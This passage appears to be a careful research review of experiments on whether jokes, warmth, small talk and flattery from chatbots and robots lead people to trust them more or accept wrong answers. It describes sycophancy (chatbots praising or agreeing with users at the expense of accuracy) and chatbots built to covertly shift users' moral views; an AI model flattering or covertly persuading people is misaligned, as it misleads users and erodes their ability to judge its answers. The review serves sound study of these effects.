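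In *Is a humorous robot more trustworthy?*, Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2023) used a card game to measure behavior. They recruited 40 people in Kraków to play alongside Nao, a 58-centimeter humanoid robot. Nao began by telling half of them two jokes based on Polish wordplay. In one, a flying cat is called "kotlecik", a small cutlet, because "kot" means cat and "leci" means flies. With the other half, Nao talked about the weather.

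The experimenter then showed each person one red card and two black ones, shuffled them out of sight and laid them face down. After the person guessed which was red, Nao always suggested a different card. If the person asked why, Nao said it was intuition. The person then made a final choice.

Thirteen of the 20 people who had heard jokes followed the robot, compared with 16 of the 20 who had talked about the weather. If the jokes had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time (p = .288).

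This is very weak evidence that jokes make no difference. The true effect of the jokes could plausibly range from a fall of about 42 percentage points in the share of people who follow the robot to a rise of about 12. The researchers would have needed almost 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the size they observed. The result is evidence against a very large increase, but the share couldn't have risen much anyway, because four out of five people followed the robot even without jokes.

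We also can't learn much about scrutiny from this game. Neither the robot nor the player knew where the red card was, so each card had a one-in-three chance of being red and switching didn't change the odds. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya chose this design to study trust that comes from the relationship rather than from the robot's knowledge. But careful thought couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to follow the robot's advice. Some people may have switched just to be agreeable, or because the experimenter asked them to choose again.

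*Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest result in favor of humor. In this study of an exercise chatbot, 66 mostly young people recorded their steps for 10 days. One group had five conversations with a plain chatbot that helped them set goals and plan their exercise. A second group had the same conversations with a version that GPT-4 had made funnier. When users missed their target, the funny version asked whether their feet had gone on strike for higher wages. A third group had no chatbot.

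| Group | Average steps per day |
|---|---|
| Humorous chatbot | 8,349 |
| Plain chatbot | 6,210 |
| No chatbot | 6,466 |

People with the humorous chatbot walked more than they had the week before, and about a third more than people with the plain one. The plain chatbot did no better than having no chatbot.

The jokes may not fully explain why people walked more with the humorous version, which also offered "fun facts". At least one of these was a reason to exercise: even a five-minute walk improves mood and lowers blood pressure. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 tailor some of the facts to what each user had told the chatbot. People may have walked more because they learned something, or because the chatbot seemed to pay attention to them.

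The researchers found that the humorous chatbot made people more engaged (for example, they wanted to keep working with it) but no more motivated to change their habits. They estimate that engagement accounted for about 720 of the extra steps and left about 1,470 unexplained. They still describe engagement as a complete explanation, because the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant.

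Even if the humor did get people walking, it may not have made them less critical. The advice was sound, and users chose their own targets. Jokes could help by keeping people in the conversation, since someone who loses interest in a dull chatbot won't follow even good advice. Researchers could test whether engaged users also follow bad advice by having the chatbot give some bad exercise advice.

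Jokes might also get people to obey a machine. Ushijima, Satake and Kanda (2024), in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*, wanted a security robot to stop people from cutting in line. They collected 500 jokes from professional writers in Japan, such as one telling a line cutter that the back of the line is a lovely place to relax. Other people rated the jokes in thousands of simulated scenes, and the researchers used the ratings to train software that picks a joke to suit the situation.

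In the main experiment, 350 people watched a video of someone of their own age group and gender cutting in line and imagined being that person. They then watched a robot respond with a joke in one clip and an ordinary request in another. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely each response was to stop them. The jokes averaged 5.27 and the ordinary requests 4.65, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

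The comparison favored the jokes because the software had selected each one for its predicted effect, while the researchers drew the ordinary requests at random from the five most common. The participants were also predicting how they would behave in an imaginary line, where it's easy to be considerate. In earlier research with a real robot, about half of 160 people ignored its request to stop using their phones while walking.

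Some of the jokes probably worked by embarrassing people. In one that scored high for both discomfort and effectiveness, the robot remarked that the exhibition must be fascinating if the person was cutting in line to see it, which is closer to a reprimand than to rapport. The software predicted that a self-defeating joke, in which the robot called itself useless, would be among the weak ones, with a score of 2.71. The line cutters also already knew that they were breaking a rule. The robot was asking them to behave, and they didn't have to judge whether anything it said was true.

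### Jokes after a mistake

A user who has just caught a chatbot making an error has good reason to check its next answer, but several studies suggest that a joke at this point makes people more forgiving. According to Ushijima and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that people rated a service robot more highly when it responded to a failure with humor, provided the failure wasn't severe. Green and colleagues found that when a robot failed a task, humor reduced the damage to people's opinion of its warmth, competence and standing as a teammate.

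*Intentional or Designed?* describes similar research on AI customer service, in which humorous replies made customers more tolerant of failures, partly by making the AI seem warmer and more competent. The effect depended on how much time pressure customers were under.

The effect on perceived competence is the worrying one, because people who think a robot is more competent after it jokes about a mistake may watch it less closely than its record warrants. A robot that drops a tray and makes a good joke about it may deserve some credit for noticing the mistake, but the joke is no evidence that it will carry the next tray safely. A serious apology could also make the robot seem more competent, so the proper comparison is between a funny apology and a serious one that admits the same mistake.

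Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test with 160 people whether a humorous apology from a robot restores more trust than a generic one. Participants will work with a simulated warehouse robot that shows them numbered boxes, and click to confirm or reject each one. The robot will either deliver a box late, which loses a few points, or fetch the wrong box, which loses more. It will then make one of the two apologies. The researchers expect humor to restore more trust after the small error, but to lose this advantage or backfire after the serious one, because people may feel that the robot isn't taking the problem seriously.

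The researchers plan to measure trust by questionnaire. The same task could measure scrutiny, because participants have to decide whether each box is right. If the robot fetched another wrong box after its apology, the researchers could see whether people who had heard the joke were more likely to confirm the box. Recovered trust would be harmless if people still caught the wrong boxes.

Even without jokes, people are slow to give up on a bad assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two, and gave people feedback after each of four rounds. When the person and the assistant had disagreed, the helpful assistant persuaded people 80 percent of the time in the first round and 95 percent in the fourth. The unhelpful assistant's rate fell from 56 to 35 percent. In a final test, however,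 it still persuaded people 61 percent of the time, probably because they were less sure of their own answers.

Nobody knows whether jokes would slow this learning. If an assistant that laughed off each error still persuaded half of the people who disagreed with it in the fourth round, playful rapport would be sustaining trust despite the assistant's record. A single question about trust at the end could miss this, since people who had heard the jokes might call the assistant charming but unreliable even if it had kept persuading them.

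### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varied a chatbot's humor and then counted how many of its right and wrong answers people accepted. The film chatbot's recommendations were neither right nor wrong, and Nao's advice was a blind guess. The exercise chatbot made sensible suggestions. In the rock-classification experiment by Ceha and colleagues, people taught the joking agent instead of learning from it.

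Researchers could test the effect of jokes with an existing method. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people right and wrong answers from a language model and measured how much they relied on each kind. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both. People relied less on the wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when their explanations contained inconsistencies. A researcher could keep the same answers and add a joke to half of them.

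Such an experiment wouldn't need a huge number of people. Suppose jokes raised acceptance of wrong advice by about eight percentage points, as in the invented case of the car buyers, but didn't change acceptance of right advice. If every judgment were independent, each group would need to judge roughly 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If each person judged eight of each, the two groups would need about 250 people in total, fewer than took part in the experiment on explanations and sources.

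Choosing a comparison would be harder. If one chatbot joked with users while the other just answered, any difference could come from the jokes, the friendliness, the longer conversation or extra information like the exercise chatbot's fun facts. Adding a third chatbot that was equally friendly and talkative but never joked would help to isolate the effect of the jokes. The researchers would also have to let users joke back. Adding a pun to a wrong answer would test humor, but users may treat an answer quite differently after spending ten minutes teasing the chatbot.

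## Does a warm, friendly style make people accept wrong answers?

A warm style may make people slightly more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, but there is little evidence and some of it suggests the opposite. The evidence also bears on playful rapport only indirectly, because the researchers made chatbots friendlier with compliments, emojis and enthusiasm, and didn't set out to make any of them funny. One study comes close to the missing experiment on jokes. People saw both right and wrong answers from a warm or a neutral chatbot, and the researchers recorded which answers they accepted.

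### Trivia answers with and without enthusiasm

That experiment comes from *The Decision to Verify*, as does the question about elephants and mirrors. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the correct answer is a tiger known as the Champawat tigress.

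Each person had either a warm chatbot or a neutral one, and saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The researchers generated the neutral answers with GPT-4.1, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them so that the two versions would differ only in style. This design doesn't test another possible danger, that training a model to be warm can make its answers less accurate.

After each question, participants had to report which option the chatbot had chosen, which confirmed that they had read its answer. They could ask it more questions, open a Google search with a button, or use any other source. They rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Both scores are above the midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one.

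The table shows how the warm chatbot changed what people did, compared with the neutral one. The effects are in log-odds, as in the researchers' statistical models. Zero means no effect, and a positive number means people were more likely to do something with the warm chatbot.

| What people did | Effect of warmth | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 |
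| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 |
| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | .347 |
| Chose the correct option, all questions | 0.18 | 0.15 | .225 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.84 | .388 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 0.77 | .751 |
| Opened any other website | −0.59 | 0.88 | .502 |

An effect of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50 percent chance of accepting a mistake from the neutral chatbot would have a 67 percent chance of accepting it from the warm one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 80 percent. The average rise across the group would be smaller, probably nearer 10 percentage points, because people differed a lot in how readily they agreed. Tone would hardly affect those who almost always or almost never agreed.

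Warmth had almost as large an effect when the chatbot was right (0.66) as when it was wrong (0.72), though only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so we have no good reason to think that warmth worked differently on right and wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the significant result, and suggest that people who find conflicting sources become unsure and that a friendly tone then nudges them toward the chatbot.

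The results look more like people becoming readier to accept any answer than like people getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower discrimination, or d′). But each person judged only three answers of each kind, so the results don't rule out a drop in discrimination.

People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers without becoming clearly less accurate, partly because each question had four options and only one was correct. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one, so the warm chatbot may have partly moved people from one mistake to another. People also accepted more of its right answers, which is probably why the estimate for accuracy on all questions is slightly positive.

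The experiment is less informative about checking. The researchers found no significant effect of warmth on whether people opened other pages, but they could easily have missed a real one. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points in the use of ordinary websites to a rise of about 7 points. Checking was also largely a matter of habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. To have an effect on these people, a few compliments would have had to change a firm habit.

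Checking ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either. This may be because the researchers chose each wrong answer from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. People who tended to consult other AI sources did get more answers right. If warmth had reduced web searches in this experiment, it might not have made people much less accurate.

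There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. The researchers tested the effect of warmth in eight main models, and only one gave a p-value below .05. They had predicted that people would agree more with the warm chatbot in general, but the test that combined right and wrong answers was not statistically significant (p = .077).

The researchers also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots, their confidence in their own answers and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. They measured all three after people had seen the chatbot's answers, so the warm style could have influenced all three. If it made people trust chatbots more, for example, adjusting for trust would hide part of its effect. The adjustment could also exaggerate the effect. A plain comparison of how often the two groups agreed with the chatbot would be easier to interpret.

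### When the neutral assistant persuaded people most

The same researchers got a different result when they replaced trivia with a policy decision. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 participants from the United Kingdom about Harborview, an imaginary city with worsening floods. Experts had assessed a planned system of automatic flood barriers and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

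They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again. Every version used the same arguments, but the warm ones praised people's questions and added emojis. Half of the versions, both warm and neutral, tailored their explanations by drawing analogies with the person's job, studies or hobbies.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
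|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (plausible range 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, warmth seemed to make it 4.0 points more persuasive, but this could easily be noise. Averaged across the tailored and untailored assistants, warmth made little difference, so the experiment doesn't show that friendliness generally makes an assistant less persuasive.

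Warmth made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In both the neutral and warm groups, 57 percent of those who had first approved the budget switched after talking to the assistant. With about 150 people in each group, the true difference could still be as large as 11 percentage points in either direction.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons the neutral assistant succeeded but tested none of them. It may have seemed cold but competent, and they cite research in which people who wanted to be accurate found competent but cold sources more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones. Praise may also have made people suspect that an assistant that praised them was trying to persuade them. Emojis could have made an assistant that used them seem less competent, as emoticons do in formal settings.

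These explanations fit the untailored assistants better than the tailored ones. The warm, tailored assistant used the same praise and emojis, but it was about as persuasive as the plain, neutral one. The researchers suggest that references to someone's hobbies suit a friendly assistant and clash with a neutral one. They also think the analogies may have diluted the arguments by adding about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget.

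People rated the plain, neutral assistant highest for being honest and unbiased, with an average of 5.09 out of 7 compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others. We would expect this if it seemed more competent, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The warm answers were also easier to read, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of friendliness from that of simpler wording.

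The experiment can't show whether warmth leads people to accept wrong answers, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct one.

### Compliments, agreement and trust

Friendly chatbots often praise users and agree with them. The tendency to do either at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied praise and agreement separately. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone, and with each tone it either adopted the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides.

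Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang estimate that these differences affected trust, since people who found the chatbot authentic tended to trust it more. But compliments also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which tended to go with higher trust too.

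Participants' comments help explain the pattern. Twenty-six people who used the version that both praised and agreed with them were skeptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". The researchers had also instructed one man's neutral chatbot to agree with him, but he thought it took his side because he was making good points.

Quiet agreement may therefore be riskier than gushing agreement, because people can mistake it for an independent opinion. Sun and Wang didn't give participants wrong answers to test this, and they found no overall change in opinions of self-driving cars. The evidence for the difference in authenticity is also modest (p = .033). Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

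Playful rapport doesn't have to include flattery. A chatbot that teases someone about their opinion, for example, might not make them suspicious the way constant compliments do. This experiment can't show whether the user would then trust it too much.

Yazan and colleagues cite a finding from *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) as an example of emotional trust. People trusted an AI financial adviser more when it had an extroverted personality, even though its advice was objectively worse.

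An extroverted manner may have outweighed the quality of the advice, or people may have been unable to judge the quality. The second seems likely for financial advice, which can take years to prove right or wrong. If people can't judge the advice, even a small difference in manner could decide which adviser they trust. But trusting an adviser more doesn't necessarily mean acting on more of its bad advice, and extroversion isn't the same as warmth or humor.

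### Changing minds with facts

Manner seems to matter less when people have a lot of evidence to consider. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, such as that NASA faked the moon landings, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then tried to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, 1,290 people each had one of several versions of this conversation. The table leaves out two versions that only changed how the researchers measured belief.

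| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

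Only the version without facts was clearly less persuasive than the standard one. To see what the AI did differently, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies. They grouped these into broader categories, including facts and evidence, rapport and common ground, and stories.

When the researchers told the AI to inform people or to be brief, its rapport scores fell by 1.42 and 1.12 standard deviations, respectively, but it mostly kept its evidence. Both versions reduced belief by at least as much as the standard version did. Without facts, the AI used about as much rapport as the standard version and told more stories, but it was much less persuasive. Building rapport was therefore not necessary for a large effect, and it couldn't make up for missing evidence.

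In a second experiment with 903 people, some participants had even less opportunity to build a relationship because they received a single message about their theory instead of having a conversation. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect. An unrelated conversation, such as one about whether cats or dogs make better companions, reduced belief by only 1.4 points.

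Rapport could still make a modest difference. In the first experiment, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between versions, more than half of the standard effect. Telling the AI to inform rather than persuade could plausibly have made it up to 3.7 points less persuasive, about a third of that effect. The researchers also removed rapport from an ordinary AI conversation rather than adding ten minutes of banter.

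The participants also differed from most people who ask a chatbot about trivia. They had already thought about their theory and could compare the AI's evidence with their own reasons for believing it, so they had less need to judge the evidence by the AI's manner.

This research also doesn't show that attending to the facts protects people from wrong answers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues cite two studies of political persuasion in which inaccurate claims could be as persuasive as accurate ones. A chatbot that invents detailed evidence for a mistake might mislead more people than one that only flatters them.

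### Do people know what persuaded them?

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to explain in a sentence or two why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. They analyzed explanations from 584 people whose belief had fallen and 474 whose belief had not. The persuaded people overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and reasoning that addressed their own beliefs. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

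The way the researchers collected and sorted these explanations may have exaggerated the role of facts. They asked persuaded people what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, which invites an answer about content rather than tone. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into categories. The facts and logic category was broad, including appeals to common sense and any mention of the AI addressing someone's doubts.

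A more basic problem is that people can't observe how they would have responded to a colder version of the same message. In the trivia experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked everyone how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of them saw it as a negative. One complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". If the warm style did increase agreement with wrong answers, hardly anyone noticed the effect on themselves.

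Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, offer another reason for doubt. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral arguments.

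When the first chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with the other chatbot. Yet people found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so their opinions of the chatbots didn't show which one had influenced them.

The size of this influence is uncertain. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone had given a high rating and for strictness when they had given a low one, but extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, even without persuasion. The comparison ratings started near the middle, at about 5.5, so they had less room to drift this way. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They infer from the similar ratings for likability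 and convincingness that people were unaware of the persuasion attempt, but some may have noticed it without liking the chatbot any less.

People's explanations are therefore weak evidence about what changed their minds. In the conspiracy experiments, the main evidence that facts changed people's minds comes from the randomized comparisons, and the participants' explanations agree with it. Asking users whether a chatbot's jokes had swayed them would tell us little unless researchers also compared people who saw the jokes with people who didn't.

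### Why the results differ

The tasks gave people different amounts of information to judge by. In the trivia experiment, people saw the chatbot's answer before committing to their own, and they rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7. Those who didn't search had little to judge the answer by except the chatbot's manner and its links. In the flood experiment, people had already read the experts' assessment and formed a view, and the assistant gave them several arguments to consider. Theories of persuasion predict that people will rely more on manner when they have less other information.

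The stakes might matter too. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis at the University of Washington, Su had 227 people read a conversation in which a woman named Anna asked a chatbot about protecting an online account or wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot gave the same advice in either a supportive or a precise style. In the riskier version of the account story, somebody had tried to break into Anna's accounts and her login details had leaked.

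Supportive wording increased emotional trust in the chatbot. People with more emotional trust were more likely to follow its advice, but only when the risk was low. Trust in the chatbot's competence was linked to following the advice at both levels of risk, and was the stronger predictor overall. This suggests that a friendly style might sway someone choosing a film more than someone dealing with a stolen password.

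The thesis can't establish that trust caused people to follow the advice, because Su varied the chatbot's style rather than trust itself. Anna was in her 60s or 70s in the risky stories and a college student in the safer ones, so readers may also have been responding partly to her age.

Stakes don't easily explain why the trivia and flood-barrier experiments had different results, because participants had little to lose in either. Each trivia question was worth 10 pence, and Harborview is fictional. But people may still take a decision about public safety more seriously than a question about man-eating animals, and find a cheerful tone out of place.

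Emojis can't explain the difference by themselves either. Both warm chatbots used emojis and praised people's questions, and people rated each about 0.9 points warmer than its neutral version on a 7-point scale. Emojis alone could explain the results only if they helped the chatbot in a quiz and hurt it in a discussion of public spending.

The experiments also measured different outcomes, as the trivia results are about reliance, while Sun and Wang used questionnaires to measure trust. In the flood experiment, the tone and tailoring changed people's confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions, so results for confidence or trust may not apply to whether people accept answers.

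Chance may explain much of the remaining disagreement. If we compare only the choices people made, the results for trivia and flood barriers are both consistent with a warm style making people about five percentage points more likely to go along with the chatbot.

Detecting an effect of that size would take a much larger experiment than the trivia one, which had 597 judgments of wrong answers in total. If people accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers, each group would need to make nearly 1,600 such judgments, by the same kind of calculation as for jokes.

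## Do people check less as they get to know a chatbot?

People feel closer to a chatbot after several conversations and say they are more willing to follow its advice, but researchers have hardly tested whether people check its answers less. Any drop in checking may be small, because many people accept most of what a chatbot tells them from the start. Experiments that last a few minutes could also easily miss the effects of rapport, which builds over many exchanges.

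### Small talk with machines

Some of the earliest research on rapport with machines used small talk. In *Relational Agents* (2001), Bickmore and Cassell tested REA, a life-sized animated real estate agent on a projection screen. Eighteen people, mostly students, told REA what kind of apartment they wanted and toured two virtual ones. A hidden person operated REA from a script. REA discussed only business with some participants and also made small talk with others. In a sample script, it complains about the microphone and apologizes for its voice, calling it "some engineer's idea of natural sounding".

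Small talk made extroverts trust REA more, but only about as much as introverts did without it, and it had essentially no effect on introverts. REA also offered each person an apartment for 50 percent more than they had said they could afford, and small talk had no significant effect on how much they were willing to pay. The experiment could easily have missed a large effect, since dividing 18 people by personality and by version of REA leaves only four or five in each group.

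*Negotiated Collusion*, a longer article on REA by Cassell and Bickmore, reports that social talk also affected how knowledgeable and credible some people found REA, depending on their personality. This is more worrying than an effect on liking, because a remark about a microphone is no evidence that the speaker knows anything about apartments.

Researchers don't agree on which users respond most. In *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019) had 30 people chat for 15 to 20 minutes with a voice agent, which matched its pace, loudness and choice of words to those of half the participants. People who spoke in an unhurried way, with long pauses, trusted the agent more when it did this, though that result compares nine people with five. People who spoke fast and tended to interrupt showed no such difference.

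Small talk can also change how people react to a machine's mistakes. Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Getting to Know Each Other*, had a Nao robot try to persuade people to agree with its rankings in two tasks. The robot made conversational errors in the first task, the second task or neither. Between the tasks, some people chatted with the robot while others did something else. The chat helped the robot regain its influence after errors in the first task, but made the robot less influential when the errors came in the second. The researchers suggest that the chat had extended a run of good performance, so the later errors stood out more.

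This may not be true everywhere. *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-Building Dialogue in Social Agents* (2018) describes a similar backfire among Americans, but the chat seemed to reduce the effect of errors among Japanese participants. The difference between the two countries was only marginally significant.

So rapport doesn't always make people more forgiving. Someone who gets along well with a chatbot might react more strongly to its first mistake, if they notice it. People evidently noticed the robot's conversational errors, since these reduced its influence, but a confident false statement about food is much harder to spot.

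### A friendly chatbot says something false

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, built a chatbot named Drew that made small talk with people before giving them false information. Drew asked how their day was going and what they liked to eat, and said its favorite cuisine was Italian. It then claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, made more small talk, and then received a correction from Drew itself, a web page, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

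The researchers recruited 120 people, but judging from their statistics, the main analyses covered 102. All ratings in this table are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Liking for Drew | Trust in Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 6.25 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 6.07 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 6.18 | 4.76 |

The three corrections worked about equally well. People trusted Drew more when it corrected its own error than when they learned of the error from someone else, but they liked it about the same in every group.

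Sen and Lee randomized only the source of the correction. Everyone made small talk with Drew, and the researchers measured rapport by questionnaire at the end, so the experiment can't show whether small talk made people more likely to believe the false claim. It also can't show that Drew persuaded them, because the claims were common misconceptions that many participants may have believed already, and nobody rated the claims before Drew brought them up.

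The closest evidence about rapport is a correlation. When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves tended to change their minds more (r = .38). This link did not appear when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the web page. Sen and Lee conclude that people who felt connected to Drew thought about its correction more deeply. But they might just have deferred to Drew, believing its correction as readily as they would have believed another mistake. The group had 33 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .04 to .64.

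A few participants looked back on Drew's friendliness with suspicion. One said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". Another felt that Drew had used friendliness to cover up a lie. Both had learned of the error from another source. When Drew had corrected itself, people often took this as a sign of honesty, and some said they now trusted it more. Catching one error is some evidence that a chatbot checks its work, but it doesn't show how many errors the chatbot has missed. As with humorous apologies, it would be useful to test whether people catch the chatbot's next error.

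### Five days of advice

Fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know Drew. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about them.

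People's closeness to all three versions rose by an average of 0.15 points per session, from about 4. They also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day, and their stated willingness to follow its advice rose by 0.08 points per session. Personalization didn't make people feel closer. In the first session it made them less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for a stranger to know so much.

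These trends fit the idea that familiarity makes people less guarded, but they have other explanations. The chatbot may have given good advice, which would justify the higher ratings. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that closeness and the sharing of personal information rose together, and that their study can't show whether either caused the other. The same is true of closeness and willingness to take advice.

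After the fifth conversation, the researchers tested overreliance directly by having the chatbot suggest unusual uses for a household item, some of which were impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, so they had a reason to reject impossible suggestions. People who had used the personalized versions accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

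Personalization made little difference to overreliance in the test. The test can't show whether five days of acquaintance did, because all three groups had known their chatbot equally long and were tested only once. Testing some people on the first day could have shown whether people accepted more impossible suggestions as they grew closer to their chatbot.

### Does experience correct misplaced trust?

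*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested in four experiments whether people who use a bad assistant for long enough find out that it is bad. In the first, people gradually relied less on an assistant that was always wrong, but they learned the correct answer after every conversation. The researchers then repeated the experiment without telling people the answers.

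This time, experience didn't help people judge the assistant. After four rounds, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 89 percent of people to change their answer to a fifth question, compared with 90 percent for an assistant that had been right every time. Trust was high in the first round and fell only when people found out about mistakes, though the researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good assistant.

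People had felt unsure about that fifth question, so it made sense for them to take advice. The third experiment was a harder test. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not, and to have either a conversation with the assistant or a one-line hint. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

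| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, students learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, students did not learn the answers | 19% | 16% |

Among students who talked with the assistant and never learned the answers, 48 percent gave in to it when it had always been wrong, compared with 38 percent when it had not. The difference could easily be noise, but there was no sign that the assistant's bad record protected them.

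In the top row, 67 percent of students followed the assistant's wrong advice, although they had been right and, on average, 95 percent confident. Its four earlier rounds of sound advice had given them good reason to trust it. People can start checking a reliable chatbot less often without any banter. That can be a sensible way to save time, but it makes them more likely to miss the remaining errors.

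People had some ability to tell good advice from bad when they knew something about the subject. In each of the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the person had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 84 percent of people if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.8, roughly twice that of the car buyers. On the questions people felt least sure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so this failure to tell good advice from bad may be common.

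Even without learning the answers, people suspected that the bad assistants were wrong more often than the good one, but they acted no differently.

The experiments didn't vary rapport, and the conversations in the first one lasted little more than a minute. Conversations were much more persuasive than one-line hints, but the assistant's arguments alone could explain this. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. However, the researchers didn't assign it at random, so the assistant may have used more of it with people who were already changing their minds.

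If banter made users slower to look up the right answer, it could keep them from getting the feedback that corrects misplaced trust. Rapport could then have a large effect over months even if it barely changed how people judged any single answer, though none of these studies tested this.

### Checking in real conversations

People in experiments know they are being studied, and they rarely care much about the answers they get. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined how people respond to chatbots in their own conversations. It used two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share from several chatbots, and WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to have recorded.

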